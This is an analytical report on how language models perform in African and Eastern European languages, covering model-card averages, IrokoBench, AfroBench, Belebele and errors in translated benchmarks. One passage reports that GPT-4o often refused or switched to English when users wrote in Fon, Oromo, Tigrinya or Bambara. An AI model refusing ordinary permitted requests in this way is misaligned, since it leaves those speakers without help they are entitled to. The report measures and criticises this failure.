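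Some of the differences between companies' models may come from their reasoning effort settings. Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, Gemini at high effort and the OpenAI model at medium. On English questions, Gemini 3 Pro typically used 1,078 reasoning tokens (pieces of text), compared with 127 for GPT-5.2 Pro. Sonnet 4.6 scored about seven points higher on this test at maximum effort than with its reasoning switched off.

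Anthropic also left out a small fraction of replies because software could not read them. The Belebele paper instead counts unusable replies as wrong. If models produce more unusable replies in Igbo than in English, leaving them out makes the gap between the two languages look smaller than it is.

### Scores as a share of English

Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a help page for programmers, reports each score as a percentage of the same model's English score. An earlier version of the page gave results on professionally translated MMLU questions. Depending on the model, scores ranged from 52.7% to 80.3% of the English score in Yoruba and from 78.3% to 91.1% in Swahili.

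This scale makes weak results look better because it ignores the chance level. If the model at 52.7% scored 80% in English, for example, it answered about 42% of the Yoruba questions correctly. After subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores, its Yoruba score would be only 31% of its English score.

An earlier version of the page also described Claude's relative performance as consistent "across both widely spoken and lower-resource languages". The Yoruba scores do not support that claim, and the current version omits it. Anthropic now bases the table on Global MMLU and gives scores by language for Claude Fable 5.2 and three other current models. It also advises programmers to test any language they plan to use.

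### What an average can hide

The system cards for Anthropic's later models are less detailed than the February one. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, from June, Mythos 5 averages 93.2% on Global MMLU and 90.5% on INCLUDE, the set of local exam questions. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, Fable 5.1 averages 94.0% over the 42 languages of Global MMLU. The September card's text has no scores for individual languages, and its chart shows average accuracy, according to the caption.

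The September card has no section on INCLUDE, so it no longer has a multilingual score that covers Albanian, Belarusian, Bulgarian, Croatian, Estonian, Hungarian or Macedonian. These Eastern European languages are in INCLUDE but not in Global MMLU. The omission doesn't affect sub-Saharan languages, because INCLUDE has none.

To see how much an average can hide, take an invented example. A model scores 86% in nine languages and 96.2% in the other 33. Its average is

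(9 × 86 + 33 × 96.2) / 42 = 94.0%

which is also the average of a model that scores 94% in every language. Speakers of the nine languages would get a wrong answer 14% of the time with the first model and 6% of the time with the second.

Sonnet 4.6's actual results follow the same pattern. Its average of 88.7% combines about 82.4% in the nine African languages with about 90.4% in the other 33.

Small changes in the average also mean little. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, yet Anthropic reported 93.2% for Mythos 5 in June and 93.6% for Fable 5 in September. Fable 5.1 leads Fable 5 by the same 0.4 points, and each of these scores comes from a single run.

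### Weighting by speakers

Anthropic's averages, like IrokoBench's, count every language equally. The obvious alternative is to weight each language by its number of speakers:

weighted average = sum of (speakers × score) / sum of speakers

The table applies both methods to five of Sonnet 4.6's scores. It uses the same speaker numbers as Adelani and colleagues and Ojo and colleagues. For Swahili, it uses the lower of two figures, and it counts English as having about 19 times as many speakers as Hausa.

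| Language | Speakers (millions) | Sonnet 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1,463 | 92.9 |
| Hausa | 77 | 84.1 |
| Swahili | 71 | 87.0 |
| Amharic | 57 | 86.7 |
| Malagasy | 25 | 83.9 |
| Average, equal weights | | 86.9 |
| Average, weighted by speakers | | 91.9 |

Weighting by speakers raises the average by five points, because English has 86% of the weight. This makes poor results in African languages even harder to see, though the method may seem fairer because it counts people rather than languages. It also counts many people twice. A Nigerian who speaks Hausa and English adds to the weight of both, but the English score doesn't help her if she wants to use the model in Hausa.

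An equal-weight average is useful for judging how a model does across languages, and a speaker-weighted average for judging how it does for a typical speaker. Neither shows how well the model works in a particular language, such as Malagasy. Both also exclude every language that wasn't tested.

### From 94% to "works in Yoruba"

Yoruba is one of the 42 languages in Global MMLU, so Fable 5.1's average of 94.0% includes a Yoruba score. The average alone puts almost no limit on how low the Yoruba score could be. If the other 41 languages averaged 95.5%, Yoruba could be at 32.5%, not far above chance.

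Earlier results make that very unlikely. In the February table, the Yoruba scores of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro were 5.6 to 8.8 points below each model's average. If Fable 5.1 follows the same pattern, it scores between 85% and 88% in Yoruba. This estimate is based on other models but is probably close, and it would mean that Fable 5.1 understands exam questions in Yoruba well.

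In Anthropic's February test, the models only returned their choices in a fixed format for software to read. Saying that a model "works in Yoruba" usually means that it can also write for Yoruba speakers, who may want a letter to a landlord or an explanation of a prescription. Results in one language also differ between tasks. In Yoruba, GPT-4o scored 65.8% on the science questions and 51.1% on TruthfulQA.

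The cards also contain little information about safety in Yoruba. Anthropic tested how Sonnet 4.6 handles harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The model responded harmlessly to 99.1% of the requests in Russian. There is no such figure for any sub-Saharan language, or for any Eastern European language besides Russian.

### From 94% to "works in Wolof"

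Global MMLU has no Wolof questions, so a model could fail completely in Wolof and still average 94%. Any conclusion about Wolof must rely on its similarity to languages in the test. The test's nine African languages are a poor sample because most of them are among the African languages with the most speakers and text. On IrokoBench's version of MMLU, GPT-4o did far better in Swahili, which Global MMLU includes, than in Ewe, which it leaves out.

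Newer models have improved a great deal since then, but not equally in every language. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of translation and grammar, includes Kinyarwanda and Tigrinya, two African languages that are not in Global MMLU. On its harder translation items, GPT-5.5 at its high setting scored 0.77 in Tigrinya, up from 0.58 for GPT-5, while the Kinyarwanda score was almost unchanged, at 0.67 compared with 0.68.

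Claude Fable 5 scored 0.65 in Kinyarwanda and 0.86 in Tigrinya. Comparing these two scores directly is risky because one set of sentences may be harder to translate than the other. Comparing models within each language avoids that problem. Fable 5 scored higher than GPT-5.5 in Tigrinya and slightly lower in Kinyarwanda. A rising average on Global MMLU is therefore weak evidence that a model has improved in any particular language the benchmark doesn't cover.

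In the case of Wolof, developers can't blame a lack of tests, since Belebele and AfroBench both include it.

### Lists of supported languages

Hussen and colleagues could not find a list of supported languages for several older models, which would at least have shown which languages the companies were willing to vouch for. Anthropic's documents for newer models are also vague. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic describes Claude as multilingual and says that "Output quality varies by language", but does not name the languages in which it is better or worse. On its help page, it says Claude is capable in many languages beyond those in the table, so a Wolof speaker can't tell whether Wolof is one of them.

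Companies also signal support for languages by translating their own websites. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September 2026, has Swahili and Latvian versions. These pages show that OpenAI wants customers who read those languages, but they are not evidence of how well the model handles them. The Swahili headline awkwardly translates "a new generation of intelligence" as something closer to "a new generation of level of thinking".

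### The companies' case

Developers can fairly say that their scores have risen quickly. On ARC-Easy in Yoruba, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 31.7% and GPT-4o scored 65.8%. On Global MMLU, Sonnet 4.6 scored seven points higher in Yoruba than Sonnet 4.5, although the English score hardly changed. An average across languages is also a reasonable way to track progress between versions, as long as the languages and settings stay the same.

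Companies sometimes publish unflattering results. In the February card, Anthropic showed its new model behind Gemini 3 Pro in all 12 low-resource languages, and wrote that the losses were concentrated in African languages and that it was working on them. OpenAI paid for translations into Swahili and Yoruba and released them for others to use.

No developer can test every language, and most languages have no tests available, which is why a model card has no score for Urhobo or Kashubian. But a company that reports an average over 42 languages, including Yoruba and Ukrainian, has already measured each one, so these limits do not explain why its model card omits their individual scores.

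## The same questions put in many languages

Independent parallel tests usually include a score for each language, which the latest model cards leave out. They are also the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because the questions are the same in every language. IrokoBench, AfroBench and Belebele provide most of the evidence for African languages. There is less evidence for Eastern European languages, and much of it consists of averages.

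### IrokoBench

IrokoBench covers 17 African languages. Sixteen have all three tests, with 600 questions on inference, 500 on knowledge and 250 on mathematics. Vai, a language of Liberia and Sierra Leone, has only the mathematics test. The translators took about two months. The translators for Ewe, Lingala and Wolof worked from French, so the knowledge questions in those languages were translated twice, from English into French and then into the African language.

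Adelani and colleagues tested ten open models and six closed ones. (The published abstract mentions only four closed models, but the results table has six.) Their 2024 preprint reported an average gap of about 45% between English and the African languages. The results in the 2025 published version support this figure. Across all the models, the average score was 62.8% in English and 33.9% in the African languages, a difference of 29 percentage points, or 46% of the English score.

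The 45% is therefore a proportion, not a number of points. It also covers several small models that do badly in any language. GPT-4o, the best model of the time, lost 28 points, or 32% of its English score. The table shows average scores over the three tests for seven of the models. For the last column, the researchers used a translation system to turn the African-language questions into English before giving them to the model.

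| Model | English | African languages | African questions machine-translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.9 | 59.0 | 49.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.6 | 58.3 | 49.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.7 | 45.0 | 49.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 76.3 | 37.1 | 48.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.5 | 34.0 | 46.5 |
| Command-R | 71.7 | 25.6 | 45.4 |
| Aya-101 | 39.3 | 28.6 | 29.7 |

Aya-101, which was built for 101 languages, has the smallest gap in the table, but only because it does badly in English, so the gaps need to be read alongside the scores. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are only two points apart in English but 14 points apart in the African languages. Someone who chose the cheaper model based on its English results would therefore lose much more performance in the African languages than in English.

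### Translating before asking

Twelve of the 16 models did better on questions that NLLB-200 had translated into English than on the originals in African languages. Command-R scored 20 points higher on the translations, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each scored about nine points lower.

Except for Aya-101, the models in the table score between 26% and 59% on the questions in African languages, but only between 45% and 50% on the machine-translated ones. Their English scores show that they could have answered far more of the original questions, so translation errors apparently held them all to about the same level. As the Hausa results suggested, translating first raises scores when the translation system handles the language better than the model does, and lowers them otherwise.

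Whether translating the questions helps varies by language, even for one model. On the knowledge test, GPT-4o did better with translated questions in only three of 16 languages: Amharic, Ewe and Twi. In mathematics, translation raised GPT-4o's Ewe score from 8.8% to 23.6% but lowered its Wolof score from 28.0% to 16.0%. Adelani and colleagues suspect that NLLB-200 translates Wolof poorly.

These results are a weak guide to whether a Wolof speaker today should translate questions into English before asking a chatbot, because both chatbots and translation systems have changed. Even where translating first works, the user gets an answer in English that then needs translating back.

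### AfroBench and smaller specialised models

AfroBench has 15 kinds of task, compared with three in IrokoBench, so it shows whether the same models also struggle with simpler work, such as finding the names in a news article. Ojo and colleagues tested 12 models on it. Where training data existed, they compared these models with smaller ones that had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on the task itself. Most of the smaller models came from AfroXLMR, a family of models for African languages. One version, which Adelani and colleagues used, has 559 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 27 billion in Gemma 2 27B.

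The table gives average scores over the African languages in each task. The tasks use different scoring rules, so scores are comparable across a row but not down a column.

| Task | Fine-tuned model | GPT-4o | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 89.4 | 62.8 | 55.1 |
| Finding names | 84.6 | 40.7 | 50.8 |
| Recognising what a user wants | 93.7 | 74.0 | 33.0 |
| Detecting hate speech | 77.2 | 63.5 | 45.5 |
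| Restoring missing accents | 79.4 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| Judging sentiment | 72.1 | 68.0 | 63.4 |
| Sorting by topic | 74.4 | 74.8 | 62.4 |
| Inference | 61.4 | 64.3 | 42.8 |
| Finding an answer in an English or French passage | 52.5 | 43.4 | 50.5 |
| Translating from English or French | 40.4 | 35.1 | 27.9 |
| Translating into English or French | 47.8 | 40.7 | 32.9 |
| Summarising | 72.3 | 66.5 | 66.4 |
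| Reading comprehension | – | 69.2 | 53.9 |
| School science | – | 85.7 | 56.3 |
| Exam knowledge | – | 60.4 | 40.5 |
| Mathematics | – | 49.8 | 27.0 |

The fine-tuned models beat GPT-4o in 10 of the 12 tasks where a comparison was possible. Ojo and colleagues report that the fine-tuned models led the large models by about 11.5 points on average. Across the 12 tasks in the table, the average lead over GPT-4o was 13 points. For a bank that wanted to sort customer messages in Hausa, a small model fine-tuned on a few thousand labelled examples was the better tool at the time.

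The small models didn't necessarily know the languages better, because fine-tuning also teaches a model how a dataset's builders label things, such as where they draw the line between abuse and hate speech. When Ojo and colleagues put five solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's hate-speech score rose from 63.5 to 69.3 and its score for restoring accents rose from 54.9 to 62.7. GPT-4o did better than Gemma on most tasks but worse at finding names. That task required a list of names separated by dollar signs, and trouble with this format seems a likelier explanation than a poorer grasp of the languages.

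Fine-tuning a model on English examples can be enough for it to match GPT-4o on a test in African languages. Adelani and colleagues fine-tuned a version of AfroXLMR on 400,000 English inference questions and then tested it on AfriXNLI. It averaged 65.7% in the African languages, slightly above GPT-4o's 64.3%.

### The gap by task and language

To compare African languages with English at a lower cost, Ojo and colleagues made AfroBench-Lite, a selection of seven tasks in 14 African languages. GPT-4o averaged 85.1 in English and 66.0 in the African languages, a gap of 19 points, and Gemma 2 27B had a gap of 37. (The paper's introduction gives these as more than 25 and more than 40, which its own table does not support.)

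GPT-4o's gap was 6 points in sorting sentences by topic and 8 in recognising what a user wants, but it rose to 23 in inference, 25 in exam knowledge and 32 in mathematics. A model can often recognise a topic from one or two familiar words, but misreading one word in a mathematics problem can lead it to the wrong answer. Good results in classification are therefore weak evidence that a model can handle harder requests, yet classification is the kind of task with the most tests in African languages.

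Among the 14 languages, the models did best in Swahili, which has the most web text, and worst in Wolof, which has the least. Azime, Alabi and colleagues, in a report discussed below, found a rank correlation of 0.85 between the amount of web text in a language and GPT-4o's topic-sorting score relative to its English score, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. For translation, the correlation was 0.64. They caution that 14 languages is a small sample. The amount of text evidently matters, but it leaves much of the difference between languages unexplained, especially in translation.

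### Reading comprehension in both regions

Belebele is the best test for comparing how well models work in African and Eastern European languages, because it has the same reading questions in many languages from both regions. The scores below come from mSTEB, a collection of multilingual tests that includes Belebele. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) reprints them by region.

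| Region | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 60.6 | 70.2 | 77.0 |
| Southern Asia | 78.6 | 83.0 | 84.7 |
| Eastern Europe | 89.2 | 92.8 | 86.2 |
| Rest of Europe | 90.3 | 92.6 | 87.2 |

For all three models, the average score in Eastern European languages is within about a point of the average in other European languages. The average in African languages is 9 to 29 points below the Eastern European one, depending on the model. Since the passages contain the answers, missing knowledge can explain very little of this difference.

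The Eastern European average covers only the region's languages that are in Belebele, mostly state languages with plenty of text. It doesn't measure how well models work in Belarusian, Rusyn or Romani. The African average includes Bambara and Fulfulde, which have far less text than any Eastern European language in Belebele, so part of the difference between the averages comes from which languages each one includes.

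### Macedonian, Ukrainian and the languages of the EU

Macedonian is in Belebele and also has its own set of tests. In *Towards Open Foundation Language Model and Corpus for Macedonian*, Krsteski, Tashkovska and colleagues (2025) put together seven tests, six of everyday reasoning and one of reading. They translated from an existing Serbian version rather than from English, because Serbian is close to Macedonian in grammar and culture. To keep the word order natural, they translated each question as a full sentence with a placeholder where the answer would go, then removed the placeholder.

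They tested nine models. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest average, 54.5%, followed by their own model, domestic-yak, with 53.5%. Domestic-yak is Llama 3.1 8B with further training on Macedonian text, and the original averaged 46.7%. Three of the tests give two possible answers per question and the other four give four, so random guessing would average about 36%. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, averaged 35.3%, so its score may reflect only guessing.

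These low scores don't show a language gap, because Krsteski and colleagues give no English results for the same models. The questions could be hard for models of this size in any language. The ranking is also uncertain. In a separate survey, 35 native speakers compared answers from domestic-yak and a larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They preferred domestic-yak's answers 64% of the time and the Llama model's 27%.

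In *EuroLLM-9B*, Martins, Alves and colleagues (2025) tested their own model and 13 others on common English tests translated into EU languages. Their results for Gemma 2 9B are the most useful for comparing the regions, because Ojo and colleagues also tested that model. It averaged 65.1% on MMLU across the official EU languages. On AfriMMLU, it scored 69.8% in English and 36.1% in the African languages. The two versions of MMLU cover different subjects, and only the European test included solved examples in the prompt. Neither difference seems large enough to explain the 29-point gap between the EU and African languages.

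The EU average can hide weak results in some languages, just as the companies' averages can, because it combines Estonian and Slovak with German and French. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), on a larger successor, also leads with averages over the EU's official languages and puts the results for single languages in an appendix.

The EU average does not include Ukrainian, which Martins and colleagues list among 11 additional languages their model supports and report separately. The regional Belebele scores and the companies' results for groups of languages suggest that the gap between Ukrainian and English is small, but both are averages over many languages. A translated test that scored the same model in Ukrainian and English, using the same prompt, would be better evidence.

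### How far the gaps have narrowed

Testing successive versions of one model family on the same questions shows progress most clearly. The table compares Gemma 2 27B (2024) with Gemma 3 27B (2025) on AfroBench-Lite.

| Task | Gemma 2, English | Gemma 2, African | Gap | Gemma 3, English | Gemma 3, African | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising what a user wants | 84.0 | 31.4 | 52.6 | 79.6 | 55.2 | 24.4 |
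| Sorting by topic | 89.3 | 66.6 | 22.7 | 87.3 | 74.2 | 13.1 |
| Inference | 67.8 | 43.7 | 24.1 | 65.5 | 51.2 | 14.3 |
| Reading comprehension | 93.4 | 52.1 | 41.3 | 93.4 | 62.4 | 31.0 |
| Exam knowledge | 75.6 | 40.8 | 34.8 | 74.2 | 44.4 | 29.8 |
| Mathematics | 85.6 | 30.6 | 55.0 | 87.6 | 47.5 | 40.1 |
| Translation | 68.5 | 39.1 | 29.4 | 68.9 | 33.1 | 35.8 |
| Average | 80.6 | 43.5 | 37.1 | 79.5 | 52.6 | 26.9 |

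The average gap shrank by ten points, almost entirely because the African scores rose. The gap narrowed most in recognising what a user wants, and by about 15 points in mathematics. It narrowed by only five points in exam knowledge, and it widened in translation.

Scores in African languages matter more than their gap with English, because the gap can narrow with almost no gain for African users. From OpenAI's GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, the average gap on AfroBench-Lite fell from 19 points to 14, but the African average rose only from 66.0 to 67.0, while the English average dropped by four points.

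Small open models have improved faster. In *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested two generations of Alibaba's small Qwen model on the AfroBench-Lite tasks in 20 African languages. The average score rose from 31.5 for Qwen 3 4B to 46.0 for Qwen 3.5 4B. Scores rose from 22 to 59 for recognising what a user wants, from 42 to 56 for reading and from 8 to 21 for mathematics. The score for exam knowledge rose only from 34 to 39, where guessing would score 25.

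The best results by language for the strongest models of 2026 are still those Anthropic published in February, which cover only exam knowledge. They include six African languages that are also in AfriMMLU: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Shona, Swahili and Yoruba. In 2024, GPT-4o averaged 66.7% on AfriMMLU in these six languages, 21 points below its English score. In the February results, the gap in these languages was 5.5 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 6.7 for GPT-5.2 Pro and about 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The questions are not identical, since AfriMMLU has only five subjects, but the gap in exam knowledge has evidently shrunk by at least half in these languages.

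There do not seem to be comparable 2026 scores for inference or mathematics, or for Ewe, Twi and Wolof, the languages in which GPT-4o did worst. *AfriSUD* (2026), an independent study, also found that newer models did better, in this case at analysing the grammar of sentences in African languages. The models had to name, for each word, the word it depends on. With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-4o got 46% right, GPT-5.2 57% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 70%. There is no English score for comparison, so these results don't show how far the models' performance in African languages still lags behind their performance in English.

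### Old models in new reports

Independent results are published long after the models they describe are no longer in general use. In October 2025, McGill NLP's AfroBench website, *How Good are Large Language Models on African Languages?*, still listed GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the leading models. The readiness report by Azime and colleagues came out in October 2026, a month after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The newest models in its tables are GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 and Gemma 3, all available by the spring of 2025.

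The delay affects the report's recommendations about which African languages are ready for inclusion in AI safety tests. The report sorts 58 languages into 15 "fully ready", 10 "mostly ready" and 33 "emerging", based partly on how well a Gemini model translates into them. It rates Tigrinya as "emerging", but GPT-5.5 did much better than GPT-5 in Tigrinya on M-GATE's harder translation items. The other criteria, including the amount of web text and the number of speakers, change more slowly, so much of the ranking probably still holds.

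The order of the languages in these studies is more reliable than the scores. Swahili has been near the top and Wolof near the bottom for almost every model. In 2024, the best model got about 60% of exam questions right in African languages, but that figure is now badly out of date for the more widely spoken ones.

### What causes a gap

A model can lose points because it understands the language poorly, lacks the knowledge, or handles the prompt badly, or because the translation is bad. Researchers can't distinguish these causes from a single score, but they can often do so by changing one thing at a time.

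Asking the same question in English shows whether the model lacks the knowledge, as it did for the Hausa questions on microeconomics and global facts. The other African languages follow the same pattern. GPT-4o's gap averaged 44 points in microeconomics and 19 in global facts. The gap was smallest in elementary mathematics, at 13 points, perhaps because numbers look the same in every language. Economics depends on technical terms, and the model may not have known the translated terms, or the translators may have had no established ones to use.

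Further training can help separate a model's understanding of a language from problems with translations and prompts. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 4B further on text in 20 African languages, along with some computer code and mathematics. Its average score in Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof, which were not among the 20, stayed at 32. After the researchers added 30 more languages, including these five, the average rose to 49. The questions and prompts had not changed, so neither bad translations nor awkward prompts can explain the 17-point gain. The model had mostly lacked exposure to the languages, although it may also have learned some facts from the new text.

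Training a model on more text in a language does not necessarily increase its knowledge. When Yu and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B mainly on ordinary text in African languages, its translation score rose from 53 to 66, but its exam-knowledge score fell from 48 to 47. In Macedonian, further training raised Llama 3.1 8B from 59% to 69% on a test of practical common sense but only from 76% to 79% in reading, which the original model could apparently already do fairly well.

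Comparing models helps to identify faulty questions. If every model scores near chance in one language on one test but does better in that language on other tests, as happened with Lingala in AfriXNLI, the first thing to suspect is the data. If only one model does badly, the questions are probably fine. GPT-4o solved 78.8% of the mathematics problems in Swahili but only 68.8% in French, which it surely understands better. Gemma 2 27B solved 80.0% of the same French problems, so GPT-4o's lower score more likely came from the prompt or the way the software read its answers than from faulty questions.

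Such technical failures can have a large effect on scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged about 93% on Belebele across Europe in mSTEB but scored 63.0% on Belebele in English in AfroBench-Lite. Llama 4 scored 11.2% on four-option exam questions in English, less than half the 25% expected from guessing. By lowering the English score, these failures can make the gap between English and other languages look smaller than it is.

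Solved examples in the prompt can show whether a model misunderstood the language or only the task. In one Yoruba problem, Ryan plants two flowers a day for 15 days, and five fail to grow. Without examples, GPT-4o answered 30. With eight solved examples in Yoruba, it worked through the steps and correctly answered 25. It had evidently understood much of the question the first time but left out the last step, subtracting the five flowers that didn't grow.

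The effect of the instructions' language is the least clear. IrokoBench puts English instructions around questions in African languages. As printed in the paper, the prompt that worked best for GPT-4o on AfriXNLI even describes the sentences as English. To measure the effect, researchers would have to keep the question in one language, such as Oromo, and give the instructions once in English and once in Oromo. Translating the questions into English doesn't measure it, because the instructions stay the same.

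Azime and colleagues tested something closer to ordinary use by writing to GPT-4o in a range of African languages and using software to identify the language of each reply. The model generally replied in the same language when they wrote in Swahili, French or Portuguese. In Fon, Oromo, Tigrinya and Bambara, it often refused or switched to English. A user who reads only Oromo can't use an English reply, but a multiple-choice test wouldn't detect this problem because it only checks whether the model picked the right letter.

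## How good the translated tests are

Most scores for African and Eastern European languages come from translated tests, so they depend on the translators as well as the models. Several teams have examined the translations and found both errors that lower scores and unnatural wording that seems to raise them. A difference of a few points between languages can come entirely from the test.

### A mistranslated question

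MGSM is a set of 250 English school mathematics problems that professionals translated into ten languages, including Swahili and Russian. IrokoBench's mathematics test is based on the same English problems. In one problem, a glass costs $5, but every second glass costs 60% of the price. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found that the German version gives the discount on each additional glass instead.

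Suppose the customer buys 16 glasses. In English, eight of them cost $5 and eight cost $3:

8 × 5 + 8 × 3 = $64

In German, one costs $5 and the other 15 cost $3:

5 + 15 × 3 = $50

The answer key is the same for both languages, so a model that understands the German is marked wrong. A model that gives the key's answer, 64, has either misread the German or remembered the English problem from its training data.

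Eastern European translations contain similar errors. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) describes a Slovene problem that has metres where the English has feet, so the calculation comes out wrong. Other errors do no harm. One MGSM translation has "Thursday" for "Tuesday", but most models inferred the intended day.

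Peter and colleagues repaired MGSM by having Gemini 2.5 Pro retranslate the problems that most of the strong models had failed, then checking whether models could solve the new versions. They also reworded 22 of the English problems, mostly because these were ambiguous. The table shows the language gap before and after the repairs, in percentage points.

| Model | Swahili, original | Swahili, repaired | Russian, original | Russian, repaired |
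|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.2 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.6 | 1.2 | 3.2 | −0.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 10.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.0 | 8.4 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 22.0 | 18.4 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

For the three strongest models, faulty questions explain at least half of the gap in Swahili and all of it in Russian. The smaller models still have a large gap in Swahili after the repairs, so they are worse at mathematics in Swahili. But the method favours high scores, because the team kept reworking questions that models had failed until models could solve them. Some of the original questions may have been sound but hard.

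The repairs raised Swahili scores by 3 to 7 points, depending on the model. Errors with a similar effect would explain only part of GPT-4o's 19-point gap in Hausa on IrokoBench's mathematics test.

### The score ceiling

A question is broken if its official answer no longer follows from the translated text. If a share *b* of the questions is broken, a model that understands everything can expect to score

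(1 − b) + b × g

where *g* is its chance of giving the official answer to a broken question anyway. In mathematics, *g* is close to zero. In a four-option test, it is 25% if the model guesses and lower if the faulty text points to another option. With one question in ten broken, the ceiling is about 90% in mathematics and between 90% and 92.5% in a four-option test. A perfect model would therefore seem to have a language gap of up to ten points.

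Broken questions lower the scores of strong models more than those of weak ones. Suppose a tenth of the questions in a four-option test are broken, and models score at chance (25%) on those. A model that gets 45% of the sound questions right then loses 0.1 × (45 − 25) = 2 points, while one that gets 95% right loses 7. Faults that hardly mattered when models scored near chance can now account for much of the remaining gap.

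In Anthropic's February results on Global MMLU, Gemini 3 Pro scored 6.3 points lower in Igbo than in English. The Igbo questions are machine translations that no Igbo speaker has corrected. If between 7% and 9% of them were broken, the model could be equally good in both languages. Without a count of the broken questions, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the model being worse in Igbo.

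Most translation errors do not break a question. Thellmann and colleagues measured their effect in the EU20 suite, which DeepL, a translation service, translated from English. They had GPT-5.2 mark the errors in a sample of questions and then compared eight models' answers with their answers to the English originals. About 63% of the answers they analysed were to questions with at least one marked error. An error lowered the chance of a correct answer by 6.8 points on average, so the loss over the whole test was roughly

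0.63 × 6.8 = 4.3 points

If every error had made its question unusable, the drop would have been several times larger. The 63% is also uncertain, because the places where GPT-5.2 marked errors only moderately matched those marked by professional translators.

A loss of 4.3 points is still larger than the gap of at most 3.1 points in Anthropic's February averages for the groups that include most of the Eastern European languages. The tests and models differ, but translation errors could plausibly account for the whole gap.

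Translation can also change how hard a question is without making it invalid. *IRT*, or item response theory, is a statistical method that separates the difficulty of a question from the ability of whoever answers it. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applies it to MMLU in six languages besides English. On average, 32% of the questions clearly differed in difficulty from their English versions, but in Swahili 69% did. The cause may be the translation or the models' weaker grasp of certain topics in Swahili.

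### Machine translation compared with human translation

Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks*, examined what happens to test results if a machine does the translating instead of people. They used four English tests that people had already translated into between 6 and 14 other languages:

- XNLI, the inference test on which AfriXNLI is based
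- PAWS-X, in which the model decides whether two sentences mean the same
- XCOPA, in which it picks the more likely cause or effect of an event
- XStoryCloze, in which it picks the better ending for a short story

The team translated all four tests into 198 languages with NLLB-200. Where a human translation existed, they tested XLM-R, BLOOMz and Aya-101 on both versions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the human translation, then on the machine translation.

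| Language | Test | XLM-R | BLOOMz | Aya-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | XNLI | 70 / 74 | 70 / 71 | 74 / 75 |
| Swahili | XCOPA | 66 / 58 | 60 / 63 | 79 / 83 |
| Swahili | XStoryCloze | 75 / 76 | 79 / 79 | 93 / 89 |
| Estonian | XCOPA | 69 / 73 | 52 / 52 | 87 / 84 |
| Bulgarian | XNLI | 82 / 82 | 66 / 68 | 79 / 79 |
| Russian | XNLI | 79 / 82 | 69 / 70 | 79 / 79 |
| Russian | XStoryCloze | 84 / 85 | 73 / 73 | 90 / 82 |

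The paper gives the average difference between the versions as under 1.5 points in its introduction and about 2.6% in its results section. The rounded scores in its full table give an average of about 2.0 points, ignoring the direction of each difference. Whichever figure is right, the average is small, but individual results in the table above differ by as much as 8 points.

Rajaee and colleagues also checked whether each model did well and badly in the same languages on both versions. They report an average rank correlation of 0.95, but the ten correlations in their table average 0.87, which is still strong, and range from 0.77 to 0.99. Each correlation compares languages for a single model, so these results do not show that machine-translated tests would rank models correctly.

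There is little evidence for African languages, because Swahili is the only sub-Saharan language with human translations to compare against. On the machine-translated XNLI, XLM-R scored 74% in Swahili and 69% in Hausa, but only 39% to 41% in Yoruba, Wolof and Shona. Random guessing would score 33%. XLM-R may perform poorly in those three languages, or the translations may be poor.

### Which languages the usual tests leave out

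With 198 languages, the team could also check whether the few languages in the original tests are typical. They counted a language as low-resource for a model if it made up less than 0.1% of the model's training text. According to the paper's introduction, the usual choice of languages overstates performance in low-resource languages by up to 4 points.

The paper's own results include larger overstatements. On XCOPA, the usual selection of languages overstated XLM-R's score by 4.7 points and BLOOMz's by 8.7, and on XStoryCloze it overstated BLOOMz's by 14.9. It slightly understated Aya-101's performance on two of the three tests. Test makers seem to pick the easier low-resource languages, but how much this changes scores depends heavily on the model.

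Part of the effect may come from the translations. All these averages use the machine-translated questions, and NLLB-200 translates less well into languages with little data. If the added languages have worse translations, a model will score lower in them even if it handles them as well as the others.

The models are all old and far weaker than current ones. Since broken questions lower strong models' scores more, the small differences that Rajaee and colleagues found probably understate how much machine translation errors would reduce a frontier model's score.

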